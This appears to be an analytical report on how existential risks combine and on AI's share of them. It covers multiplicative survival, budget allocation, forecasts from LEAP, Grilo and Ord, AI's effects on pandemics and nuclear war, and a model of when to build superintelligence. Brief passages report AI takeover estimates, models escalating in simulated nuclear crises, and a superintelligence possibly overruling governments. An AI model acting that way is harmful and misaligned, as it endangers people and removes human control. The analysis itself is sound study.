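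*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists "ignoring background risk" among the errors that make reducing existential risk look more valuable than it is. Correcting this error also lowers the estimated value of AI safety work, but only by about 9% on Ord's figures, because the other risks together leave a 91% chance of survival.

The formula measures only the chance that humanity gets through the whole period. If an asteroid would hit in 2040 and AI would take over in 2090, deflecting the asteroid doesn't change the final outcome, but it gives billions of people up to fifty more years, which the formula doesn't count. Anyone who values those years should discount asteroid defence by less than a factor of nine.

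When several risks are very large, the product rule also makes each success more valuable than the one before. Suppose humanity faces three independent risks of 80% each, so that its chance of survival is 0.8%. Removing one risk raises this to 4%, removing a second raises it to 20%, and removing the third raises it to 100%. Removing the first risk adds only 3.2 percentage points and removing the last adds 80, though all three removals are equally necessary to reach 100%. A government that judged each removal separately might well reject the first as pointless and never attempt the others.

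Four people wrote *A critique of The Precipice* over seven weeks for a competition to find weaknesses in the chapter on comparing and combining risks. They called the chapter's treatment of the mathematics very solid but were less happy with how Ord uses the estimates.

### How people divide money between risks

Most people's intuitions don't follow the product rule. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) illustrates this with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, even though the second change looks much better. The overall chance of survival starts at 1.6%, and rises to 3.6% with the first change and 3.2% with the second.

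They worked out the best way to spend a fixed budget on several independent risks. Let $s_i$ be the chance of surviving risk *i* without any spending, and let $a_i$ be how much each dollar adds to that chance. After spending $v_i$ dollars on each risk, the overall chance of survival is the product of the terms $s_i + a_i v_i$. One more dollar on risk *i* raises this product by the fraction

$$\frac{a_i}{s_i + a_i v_i} = \frac{1}{s_i/a_i + v_i}$$

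The next dollar should therefore always go to the risk with the lowest $s_i/a_i + v_i$. Elga and colleagues call $s_i/a_i$ the "complacency" with which we can treat a risk. It is low when humanity is unlikely to survive the risk, or when money would help a lot.

Suppose humanity faces two risks. It has a 10% chance of surviving the first, and spending the whole budget on that risk would raise the chance to 30%. It has a 60% chance of surviving the second, which the whole budget would raise to 90%. Splitting the money equally gives an overall chance of survival of 20% × 75%, or 15%. The best plan is to spend everything on the first, more dangerous risk, which gives 18%. Spending everything on the second gives only 9%, even though it raises the chance of surviving that risk by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for the first.

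To see what people do, Elga and colleagues asked American adults to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each problem described three unnamed disasters, the probability of each, and how much that probability would fall if the whole $100 million budget were spent on that disaster. Participants divided the money and explained their reasons. Each participant got six of the 120 problems. They had to pass a comprehension test before starting, and the analysis excluded anyone who then failed an attention check. That left 783 people in the main experiment and 2,072 including two follow-ups.

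People spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this by entropy, which for three risks runs from 0 if everything goes to one of them to 1.10 if each gets a third. The average was 1.03 for the participants and 0.83 for the best allocations. A split of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03, and one of 68%, 21% and 11% has an entropy of 0.83. (The comparison appears to use the average answer to each problem. If so, it probably exaggerates the effect, because averaging people who bet heavily on different risks produces an even split that none of them chose.)

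Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the participants' answers and compared it with the best allocations. Participants gave about 80% of the proper weight to how much good the money would do, but only about 27% of the proper weight to humanity's existing chance of surviving each risk, which matters only because the probabilities multiply.

To help participants, the two follow-ups described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster. One also told people how many times the whole budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk. The new wording doesn't seem to have helped, since the correlation between people's answers and the best allocations was 0.52 in both follow-ups, against 0.74 in the main experiment. One of the paper's other tests couldn't have found an effect on the answers, because three shares of a budget always average one third. The multiplying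 factors seem mainly to have confused people, as 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others.

Elga and colleagues suggest that officials compare complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, rather than judging one project at a time. They acknowledge that they tested ordinary people, not policymakers, and that real spending has diminishing returns.

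In an online discussion of the paper, Grilo raised the more basic objection that the experiment used very high probabilities. In one example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity with less than a 0.1% chance of survival before anybody spent anything. If each risk is 10% or less, the other factors in the product are close to 1, and adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer.

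Elga agreed, and said that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, which also covers how the benefit of reducing a risk depends on existing survival chances. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another. Cutting the larger risk by a small amount then does 10% more good than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. If the 90% were 80%, the advantage would be about 24%.

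Whether this matters in practice therefore depends largely on AI, because hardly anyone puts the other risks much above 10%. On Ord's estimate, cutting AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 11% more than cutting asteroid risk by one point, although the comparison is hypothetical because asteroid risk is less than one point to begin with. On Soares's estimate of 77%, cutting AI risk by one point is worth more than four times as much as the same cut in asteroid risk.

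### From a share of the risk to a share of the budget

If the risks are small and returns are steady, the best plan is to spend everything on whichever risk falls fastest per dollar, as Grilo says he would. Ord, by contrast, thinks the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable.

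He can be right if returns diminish so that doubling the spending on any risk always removes the same fraction of it. Then for spending $x_k$, the remaining risk $p_k$ is proportional to $x_k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$, and an extra dollar removes $b\,p_k/x_k$. The best budget makes this reduction equal for every risk, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would help. So $x_k$ must be proportional to $p_k$. If Ord's entries describe the risks that would remain under such a budget, AI should get about 53% of the money and asteroids about one dollar in 190,000.

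*A critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for stating this principle without justifying it and for hardly trying to estimate tractability. It traces the idea to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, where it is only a conjecture. It also argues that the risks probably aren't equally tractable. Scientists understand fairly well how a dangerous pathogen spreads, so much of the remaining work on pandemics involves engineering and policy. Nobody has a comparably precise account of how misaligned AI would cause a disaster, so money spent on reducing that risk may achieve less.

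This is a good reason not to set AI's share of the budget equal to its share of the risk. But AI risk would have to be much harder to reduce than other risks to stop being the top priority. On Ord's estimates, if we ignore diminishing returns, removing a tenth of the AI risk does as much good as removing about a third of the risk from engineered pandemics.

### AI's share of global catastrophes

The most recent large set of forecasts comparing AI with every other cause comes from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about global catastrophes from any cause and those directly from AI.

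The experts' 2% and 10% for slow and rapid AI progress, quoted earlier, come from this round. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. The median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe for nearer dates were much lower:

| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. To find AI's share of the total risk, the institute divided each expert's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes and took the median of these ratios, which was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Dividing the median AI estimate of 10% by the 15% median for all causes also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results.

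Forecasters disagreed about AI's share partly because they classified catastrophes differently. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought the main routes without AI were substantial threats in their own right. If a terrorist used a language model to design a virus, one forecaster might count the resulting pandemic as an AI catastrophe because the attack would have failed without the model, while another might say the virus was the direct cause. The two could expect the same futures and still give AI different shares. If a table included this attack in both its AI row and its pandemic row, adding the rows would count it twice.

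### Why AI's share of existential risk is different

A share of global catastrophes can't stand in for a share of existential risk, because some kinds of catastrophe are much more likely than others to be permanent. Let *A* be the probability of an AI catastrophe and *B* the probability of one from another cause, and suppose for simplicity that they don't overlap. If fractions $k_A$ and $k_B$ of them turn out to be existential, AI's share of the existential risk from these catastrophes is

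$$\frac{A\,k_A}{A\,k_A + B\,k_B}$$

This equals AI's share of the catastrophes only if the two fractions are the same. With the LEAP medians for rapid progress, *A* is 10% and *B* is about 5%, so AI's share of the catastrophes is 67%. Its share of the existential ones is 91% if an AI catastrophe is five times as likely as another kind to be existential, and 50% if it is half as likely.

Grilo's analysis shows how large the difference can be. The Metaculus forecasts covered the loss of at least 10% and at least 95% of the population. To estimate the risk of extinction from these, Grilo used his own guesses and estimates by Luisa Rodriguez, who had studied what would happen to the survivors of a collapse. For instance, Rodriguez thought that a disaster that killed 90% of people, destroyed much of the infrastructure and severely cooled the climate would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing extinction.

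At the 10% level, AI accounted for 9.6 points of a 32% total, or about 30%. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens each accounted for the same amount. But the forecasters thought that an AI disaster of this size had a 75% chance of killing more than 95% of humanity, compared with 9% for engineered pathogens and 4% for nuclear war. In Grilo's estimate for extinction, AI accounted for 2.84 points of a 4.26% total, or about 67%.

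The same pattern was weaker among the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimates imply that AI accounts for 24% of the risk of global catastrophe and 38% of the risk of extinction.

| Estimate | Outcome | AI | All causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 16.7% to 19.0% | 53% to 60% |
| Grilo | Extinction due to a catastrophe this century | 2.84% | 4.26% | 67% |
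| Grilo | Loss of over 10% of the population this century | 9.6% | 32% | 30% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Not reported | About 30% |

One of the 67% figures is AI's share of extinction risk and the other is its share of global catastrophes, so they are not directly comparable. In Grilo's analysis, about 30% of the AI catastrophes and 7% of the others lead to extinction. Applying those fractions to the LEAP medians gives AI about 90% of extinction risk with rapid progress and 65% with slow progress. This is only a rough guide because it mixes the opinions of two groups, but it suggests that the LEAP experts would give AI a larger share of existential risk than the published 67%.

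A bloodless takeover that permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential would also add to AI's share of existential risk but not to its share of global catastrophes. On the other hand, some AI disasters, perhaps including a collapse of automated infrastructure, could kill 10% of humanity and do little permanent damage. If most of the disasters the LEAP experts imagined were like that, 67% would be too high for AI's share of existential risk.

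Grilo calculated AI's share of Ord's total risk as 60% by dividing Ord's 10% for AI by Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6. Dividing every row by 1 in 6 gives shares that add up to 114%, so it is better to divide by the sum of the rows, which gives AI 53%. But Ord places dystopian regimes in "other anthropogenic risks", and if some of those regimes would depend on AI to stay in power, part of that row arguably belongs to AI. Moving the row's whole 2% to AI would raise its share to 63%.

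Grilo and Ord attribute fairly similar shares of the total risk to AI, but they differ on which risk comes second. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at over thirty times that from nuclear war, whereas Grilo puts nuclear war slightly ahead. Grilo's estimate of AI risk is less than a third of Ord's, but it makes up a larger share of the total because Grilo's estimates of the other risks are lower than Ord's by an even larger factor. Grilo's estimates are lower partly because they count only extinction.

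## How AI and the other threats change one another's probability

A war between the world's most powerful countries would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild. Ord still thinks it matters a great deal for existential risk, because countries that are fighting, or expect to fight, build more weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. He calls such a war a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of existential catastrophe by making other threats worse. The EA Forum's *existential risk factor* calls the opposite a security factor, such as a treaty that keeps rivals talking.

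### The size of a risk factor

In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord measures a risk factor by how much removing it would lower total existential risk. He guesses that ruling out great-power war this century would remove about a tenth of the total, which he puts at 1 in 6. That is a reduction of 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Let *f* be the chance that the factor arises, $r_1$ the total risk if it does, and $r_0$ the total risk if it doesn't. Then

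$$\text{size} = f r_1 + (1-f) r_0 - r_0 = f(r_1 - r_0)$$

Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three. Ord's guess then implies a total risk of 15% without the war and 20% with it. The war would add 5 points if it happened, but the factor's size is only 1.7 points because it may not happen. (This leaves out the harm that the fear of war does even if war never comes, which Ord would include.)

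These sizes can be compared with the rows of Ord's table, and by this measure great-power war is over 16,000 times as important as asteroids. But they can't be added to the table, because war's 1.7 points are already spread across its rows. They can't be added to each other either, because removing one factor may also remove some of the risk counted under another. Better relations between the United States and China, for example, might reduce both the danger of war and the danger from AI.

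Ord also worries that people could use the idea of risk factors to relabel whatever they already wanted to work on, because almost any good cause, such as better schools, reduces some risk factor a little.

### Counting a disaster twice, or not at all

AI has its own row in Ord's table and also affects other rows. Suppose a third of his 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics depends on attackers getting help from AI. Deleting the AI row lowers the total risk from 17.8% to 8.7%, treating the risks as independent. Removing advanced AI from the world would also reduce the pandemic risk, lowering the total to 7.7%. If AI also protects people from pandemics, removing it would lower the total by less.

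A pandemic that a terrorist makes with AI's help could as easily be counted in neither row as in both. Someone estimating the AI row may leave it out because the AI did what its user wanted, and Ord's row is for "unaligned" AI. A biologist estimating the pandemic row may consider only what people could do without AI. The disaster is worth 1.1 points in this example, so the rows' total is 1.1 points too high if both include it and 1.1 points too low if neither does.

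The simplest solution is to list each disaster in one row, by its immediate cause, and to report the effect of removing AI as a separate figure outside the total.

### Pandemics

Ord argues that AI could make pandemics more likely by increasing the number of people able to release a catastrophic pathogen. Very few people want to do so, but the more people who have the ability, the more likely it is that one of them will also want to use it. The historical record is reassuring only about the small group who have had this ability so far. It is weak evidence of how people would behave if a hundred times as many acquired it.

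The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) put numbers on this. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading forecasters, for the probability that in 2028 people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. These are the experts' median answers:

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
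|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the safeguards would remove about 89% of the increase. The experts also assumed that developers kept the most advanced models private, since anyone who can download a model can remove its protections.

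The assumption in the second row had already come true. OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Anyone who had given the median answers should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters and experts later that year, their median for a slightly broader event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups were presumably mostly different people, but o3's result seems to have persuaded people less than the first group had predicted.

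There was soon good reason for caution about such tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the making of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

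So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The 77 people in the later survey had tried to predict this result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with AI was a 27% success rate, while the actual rate was 5%. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely would roughly double their estimate.

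Such a trial is now more plausible. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial they reviewed is therefore good evidence about the AI of 2025 but much weaker evidence about today's.

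A separate calculation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a larger effect than the trial would suggest. It is based on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. But the calculation assumes that AI provides this ability, while the trial tested whether it does.

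None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk, so it would be a mistake to multiply Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics by five to match the experts' increase. The result would be 1 in 6, as much as his total for all existential risks. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than one that ends humanity, and help for beginners probably adds more small epidemics than huge ones. Ord had also already assumed that biotechnology would spread to many more people, and he describes AI as speeding this up.

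AI should help defenders too, though there is less evidence for this. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, compared with the roughly 50,000 that biologists had worked out when Ord wrote his book. He says this has no direct effect on existential risk. Better knowledge of proteins might speed up vaccine design, and a vaccine that arrived in six months instead of twelve would halve the time people had to rely on masks and isolation.

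For detection, Ord is most excited about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of waste water or airport air. An unfamiliar sequence that keeps doubling could reveal a new pandemic before anybody has symptoms. AI might help pick out that sequence, but the method mainly needs sequencing machines and people to run them. AI's protective effects are plausible, but there is no evidence like the trial or the surveys to show how large they are.

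### Nuclear war

AI could make nuclear war more likely by advising leaders badly in a crisis, or by giving them something new to fight about.

Experiments on the first possibility include *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models showed little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that has restrained human leaders since 1945, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. Deadlines changed their behaviour a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game without a time limit, but it won 75% of the games with one, partly because it became much more willing to escalate. However, every game had a winner, which may have made backing down look worse than it would in a real nuclear crisis, where both sides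 can lose.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, half of them crises that might escalate. In those crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Google's Gemini chose to use the weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

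When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. This inconsistency is a serious problem in an adviser, because a leader who asks once cannot know that the next answer would have been different. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. But there were no correct answers to compare the models' choices with, and a human adviser might also have recommended some of the threats.

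These experiments are evidence about how models behave, which affects the risk of war only if leaders rely on the models' advice. All nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every state would keep to this, and suggest that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of a launch decision. Rendall et al. accept that AI might also make decisions more rational and could help to monitor arms control agreements.

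They also argue, more speculatively, that superintelligence could create a new cause of war. A country with superintelligence might be able to find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a working missile defence, and the rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. A rival that saw this coming might attack first. States have fought preventive wars when they feared that another power was about to overtake them. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what would make a country more or less tempted to launch such an attack over AGI.

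Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing the rival's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that still looked harmless. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

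Fearon may well be right, but a government could start a war because it wrongly believed its weapons were about to become useless. Rendall and colleagues think the temptation to attack would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would give both powers another reason to fight over it.

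Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want each power to use the threat of attack to deter the others from a reckless bid for superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises this plan and recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead. The disagreement is partly about which danger is larger, because a threat that slowed everyone down might reduce the risk from AI but increase the risk of war.

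On Ord's figures, the direct effect of this on existential risk is small. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, so doubling it would add 0.1 percentage points to the total. The indirect effect could be larger. If an AI race raised the chance of a great-power war from one in three to one in two, the total would rise by about 0.8 points, based on the earlier example, mostly because the war would make other threats worse.

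### Asteroids

Telescopes photograph the same patch of sky repeatedly, and software looks for points of light that move. AI can help separate real objects from camera faults, link faint sightings from different nights, and decide which objects astronomers should look at again. This could speed up the search for the roughly 14,000 undiscovered asteroids big enough to destroy a city.

However good the software becomes, it will have only a tiny effect on total existential risk, because Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets is only 1 in 1,000,000. An increase in the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 10.0001% would cancel out the benefit of even a perfect defence. Finding asteroids that could destroy a city is still worthwhile, because it could save millions of lives.

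### What other disasters would do to the risk from AI

A disaster could change the AI estimate by changing *a*, the probability that superintelligence arrives within the period, or *d*, the probability that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The estimate is roughly $a \times d$. An 80% chance of arrival and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe would give Ord's 10%. A nuclear war that destroyed chip factories, power stations and data centres might halve *a*, which would lower the estimate to 5%. But if the survivors then built AI in a hurry, with less trust and less care, *d* might double, which would return the estimate to 10%.

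Even the fall to 5% would overstate the reduction in total risk, because some of the danger would have been postponed beyond this century, which the estimate doesn't cover.

A large war could delay AI by destroying the factories that make its chips. The effect of a smaller war is less clear. Governments developed the atomic bomb within a few years during the Second World War because they feared that an enemy would build it first, and the same fear could speed up AI if the chip factories survived. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for safety research, take money and people away from it, and make countries more secretive. The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can still cooperate on safety, because the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other to lose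 control of its arsenal, and presumably countries would not want their rivals to lose control of a superintelligence either.

Covid is one real case of how a pandemic affects cooperation and competition over AI. Ord had expected a clear danger to unite people, and it did for a few months, before the response split along existing national and political lines. The pandemic also didn't stop companies from competing over AI. OpenAI and DeepMind raced each other in those years, and Anthropic joined them. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would disrupt AI development much more, but Covid suggests that we shouldn't count on such a pandemic to improve cooperation.

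A large asteroid impact might unite people or set them fighting over food, and there is no modern case to learn from. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of total existential risk, because the chance that an asteroid over a kilometre wide will hit the Earth this century is about 1 in 120,000. Even if such an impact made an AI catastrophe certain, it would add no more than that to the total through its effect on AI.

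A common problem can add more existential risk than a rare disaster by making other threats more likely. Ord suggested to 80,000 Hours that the strain ordinary climate change puts on governments might raise the largest risks, such as AI, by a tenth. For a 10% risk from AI, that would add one percentage point, ten times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change. He was only sketching numbers, and his overall guess for climate change as a risk factor was between 0.1% and 1%.

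### When two catastrophes depend on each other

Ord is sceptical about disasters that require two unlikely events to happen together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. He says such combinations can matter much only if the events are somewhat correlated.

In this example, a global catastrophe from AI and one from an engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance this century, close to the Metaculus forecasts Grilo used. In the linked case below, the chance of a pandemic catastrophe is 40% in futures with an AI catastrophe, perhaps because the same careless governments allow both, but still 10% overall.

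| | Pandemic catastrophe | No pandemic catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Independent: 1%; linked: 4% | Independent: 9%; linked: 6% |
| No AI catastrophe | Independent: 9%; linked: 6% | Independent: 81%; linked: 84% |

The link lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 19% to 16% and raises the chance of both from 1% to 4%. The result would be different if an AI catastrophe caused pandemics, for example by wrecking hospitals and laboratories. If an AI catastrophe raised the chance of a pandemic catastrophe from 10% to 40%, and that chance stayed at 10% otherwise, the overall chance of a pandemic catastrophe would rise to 13%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would stay at 19%, because the additional pandemic catastrophes would all happen in futures that already had an AI catastrophe.

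The link's effect on existential risk depends on how much worse two catastrophes are than one. Suppose humanity fails to recover from a single catastrophe 5% of the time, and from two 30% of the time. The existential risk is then 1.2% if the two are independent and 1.8% if they are linked as in the table, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower when they are linked.

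## Whether superintelligence would end the other risks, and what that implies for its timing

AI can make the other threats in Ord's table more or less likely long before anybody builds a superintelligence, but a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted might remove most of them. If so, even a delay that made AI safer would leave humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids for longer.

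### State risks and transition risks

A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. Asteroid impact is the usual example. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that, if nobody deflects anything, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction, calls it a step risk. The arrival of superintelligence is the clearest example. If people built a superintelligence in 2040 and it turned out to be safe, they would not have to take the same risk again in 2041, provided that system stopped anybody else from building an unsafe one.

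The longer a state risk lasts, the more likely a catastrophe becomes. Postponing a transition can raise or lower its risk, depending on what people do in the meantime. A ten-year delay could make the arrival of superintelligence safer by allowing more alignment research, or more dangerous if cheaper chips meant that many more groups could afford to build one.

Some threats involve both a transition and a continuing risk. The spread of powerful biotechnology is a transition, but once thousands of people can make a dangerous pathogen, one of them might do so in any later year.

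### Which risks a safe superintelligence could remove

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a fast and friendly machine with advanced nanotechnology could get rid of disease in general, rather than curing one disease at a time. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also expected smarter-than-human AI to help avert nuclear risks. Bostrom's 2014 book considers the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence comes first and is safe, it can help people handle whatever comes next, but if it comes last, they have to survive the other dangerous technologies without its help and then survive superintelligence as well. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through AI alone and about an 82% chance of getting through AI, engineered pandemics and his two catch-all categories.

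McAleese (2022) makes the strongest version of the claim in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reasoning that an aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself and that its intelligence would make it powerful enough to eliminate every other risk. This argument is incomplete because eliminating a risk depends on what prevents people from removing it today, and a lack of intelligence is only one of the obstacles.

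For disease, the main obstacle is knowledge. A machine that could design a vaccine within hours would help against both natural and engineered pandemics. However, people would still have to make and deliver billions of doses, and an attacker might also have a very capable AI. For supervolcanoes, a superintelligence might invent a form of protection, or help people settle other planets so that civilisation would continue if the Earth became uninhabitable. It could presumably build an excellent asteroid defence too, but little asteroid risk remains.

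Nuclear war would be harder for a superintelligence to prevent. People already know they could prevent it by dismantling the warheads, but governments keep them because they don't trust each other. A superintelligence could propose treaties, check that countries were keeping to them, and warn leaders about the likely results of their decisions. But governments often ignore good advice, so it could be sure of preventing a nuclear war only if it had the power to overrule them.

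McAleese suggests that if biotechnology eventually lets almost anybody cause an existential catastrophe, preventing one might take universal surveillance or much better global coordination. A superintelligence that could monitor every laboratory on Earth could also keep a dictator in power indefinitely, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. Who controlled a superintelligence would therefore matter more as its ability to remove the other risks increased.

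Superintelligence might also create new risks. Faster research would probably bring forward useful inventions but also dangerous ones, including the nanotechnology weapons that worried respondents to a 2008 survey. If two rival countries each had a superintelligence, perhaps neither system could protect humanity from the other country's weapons.

People can do a lot to reduce the other risks without superintelligence. Telescopes have already produced nearly all of the fall in estimated asteroid risk. In the 2025 biosecurity survey, experts expected safeguards to remove most of the extra epidemic risk from AI. One reader, commenting online on Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that humanity could keep becoming wiser and more capable without building superintelligence. People could also get large benefits from AI tools that lacked the autonomy and generality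 of a superintelligence. If they used those tools to reduce the other risks, they would have less reason to hurry to build one.

### A model of when to stop waiting

Suppose that all the threats other than AI carry a constant yearly risk *r*. People build superintelligence in year *T*, and its arrival causes an existential catastrophe with probability *a*(*T*). If it is safe, it removes every other risk. Humanity's chance of survival is then

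$$S(T) = e^{-rT}\,(1 - a(T))$$

The first factor is the chance of lasting until year *T*, and the second is the chance of getting through the transition. Differentiating shows that waiting a little longer raises the chance of survival as long as

$$\frac{-a'(T)}{1 - a(T)} > r$$

Delaying superintelligence is worthwhile as long as each extra year of safety work raises the chance of a safe arrival by a larger proportion than the other threats reduce the chance of surviving until then. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) attributes a minimal model of this kind to Binder.

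Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000 over the next century, or about 1 in 100 million a year. Delaying superintelligence by ten years would therefore add about 1 in 10 million of risk from them. If the delay lowered the risk from superintelligence by even a thousandth of a percentage point, that reduction would be about a hundred times larger than the added risk, so asteroids are no reason to hurry.

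The non-AI rows total 8.7% a century, or about 0.091% a year, so a ten-year delay adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk. If the risk from superintelligence is 10% today, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if it brings that risk below about 9.2%. This seems a modest target for a decade of research, though researchers might not meet it.

The model also gives a stopping point. If the AI risk shrinks at a continuous rate *k*, the best time to build superintelligence is when

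$$a = \frac{r}{k + r}$$

If the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity should wait about 23 years, until the risk is just under 0.9%. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the best wait is about 18 years, and the remaining risk is 8.3%. If it falls by a thousandth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because the risk from other threats accumulates faster than the AI risk falls.

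A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war will use 1% as its *r*. If the AI risk is falling by a tenth each year, the formula implies that this government should build superintelligence once that risk reaches about 9%, roughly ten times the level that would be best for humanity. Among rival governments, those that feel least secure would have the strongest reason to build it early, and any one of them could make the decision for everybody.

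### How far the assumptions can bend

The constant *r* mixes risks that depend on time in different ways. McAleese separates them. Using Ord's figures, the state risks, which include natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change, come to only about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore reduce the AI risk by about 300 times as much as it added in state risk. McAleese concludes that humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. (It would come to about 3%.)

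But most of the non-AI risk in Ord's table comes from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows, which McAleese treats as transition risks. Together they total about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. On this view, the risk added by a delay depends on what arrives during it. If a ten-year delay meant facing dangerous new biotechnology without a superintelligence's help, it might add most of Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. If the biotechnology would have come first anyway, or not for another fifty years, the delay might add almost no risk. The constant-rate model instead spreads the 1 in 30 evenly over the century, which gives about a third of a percentage point per decade.

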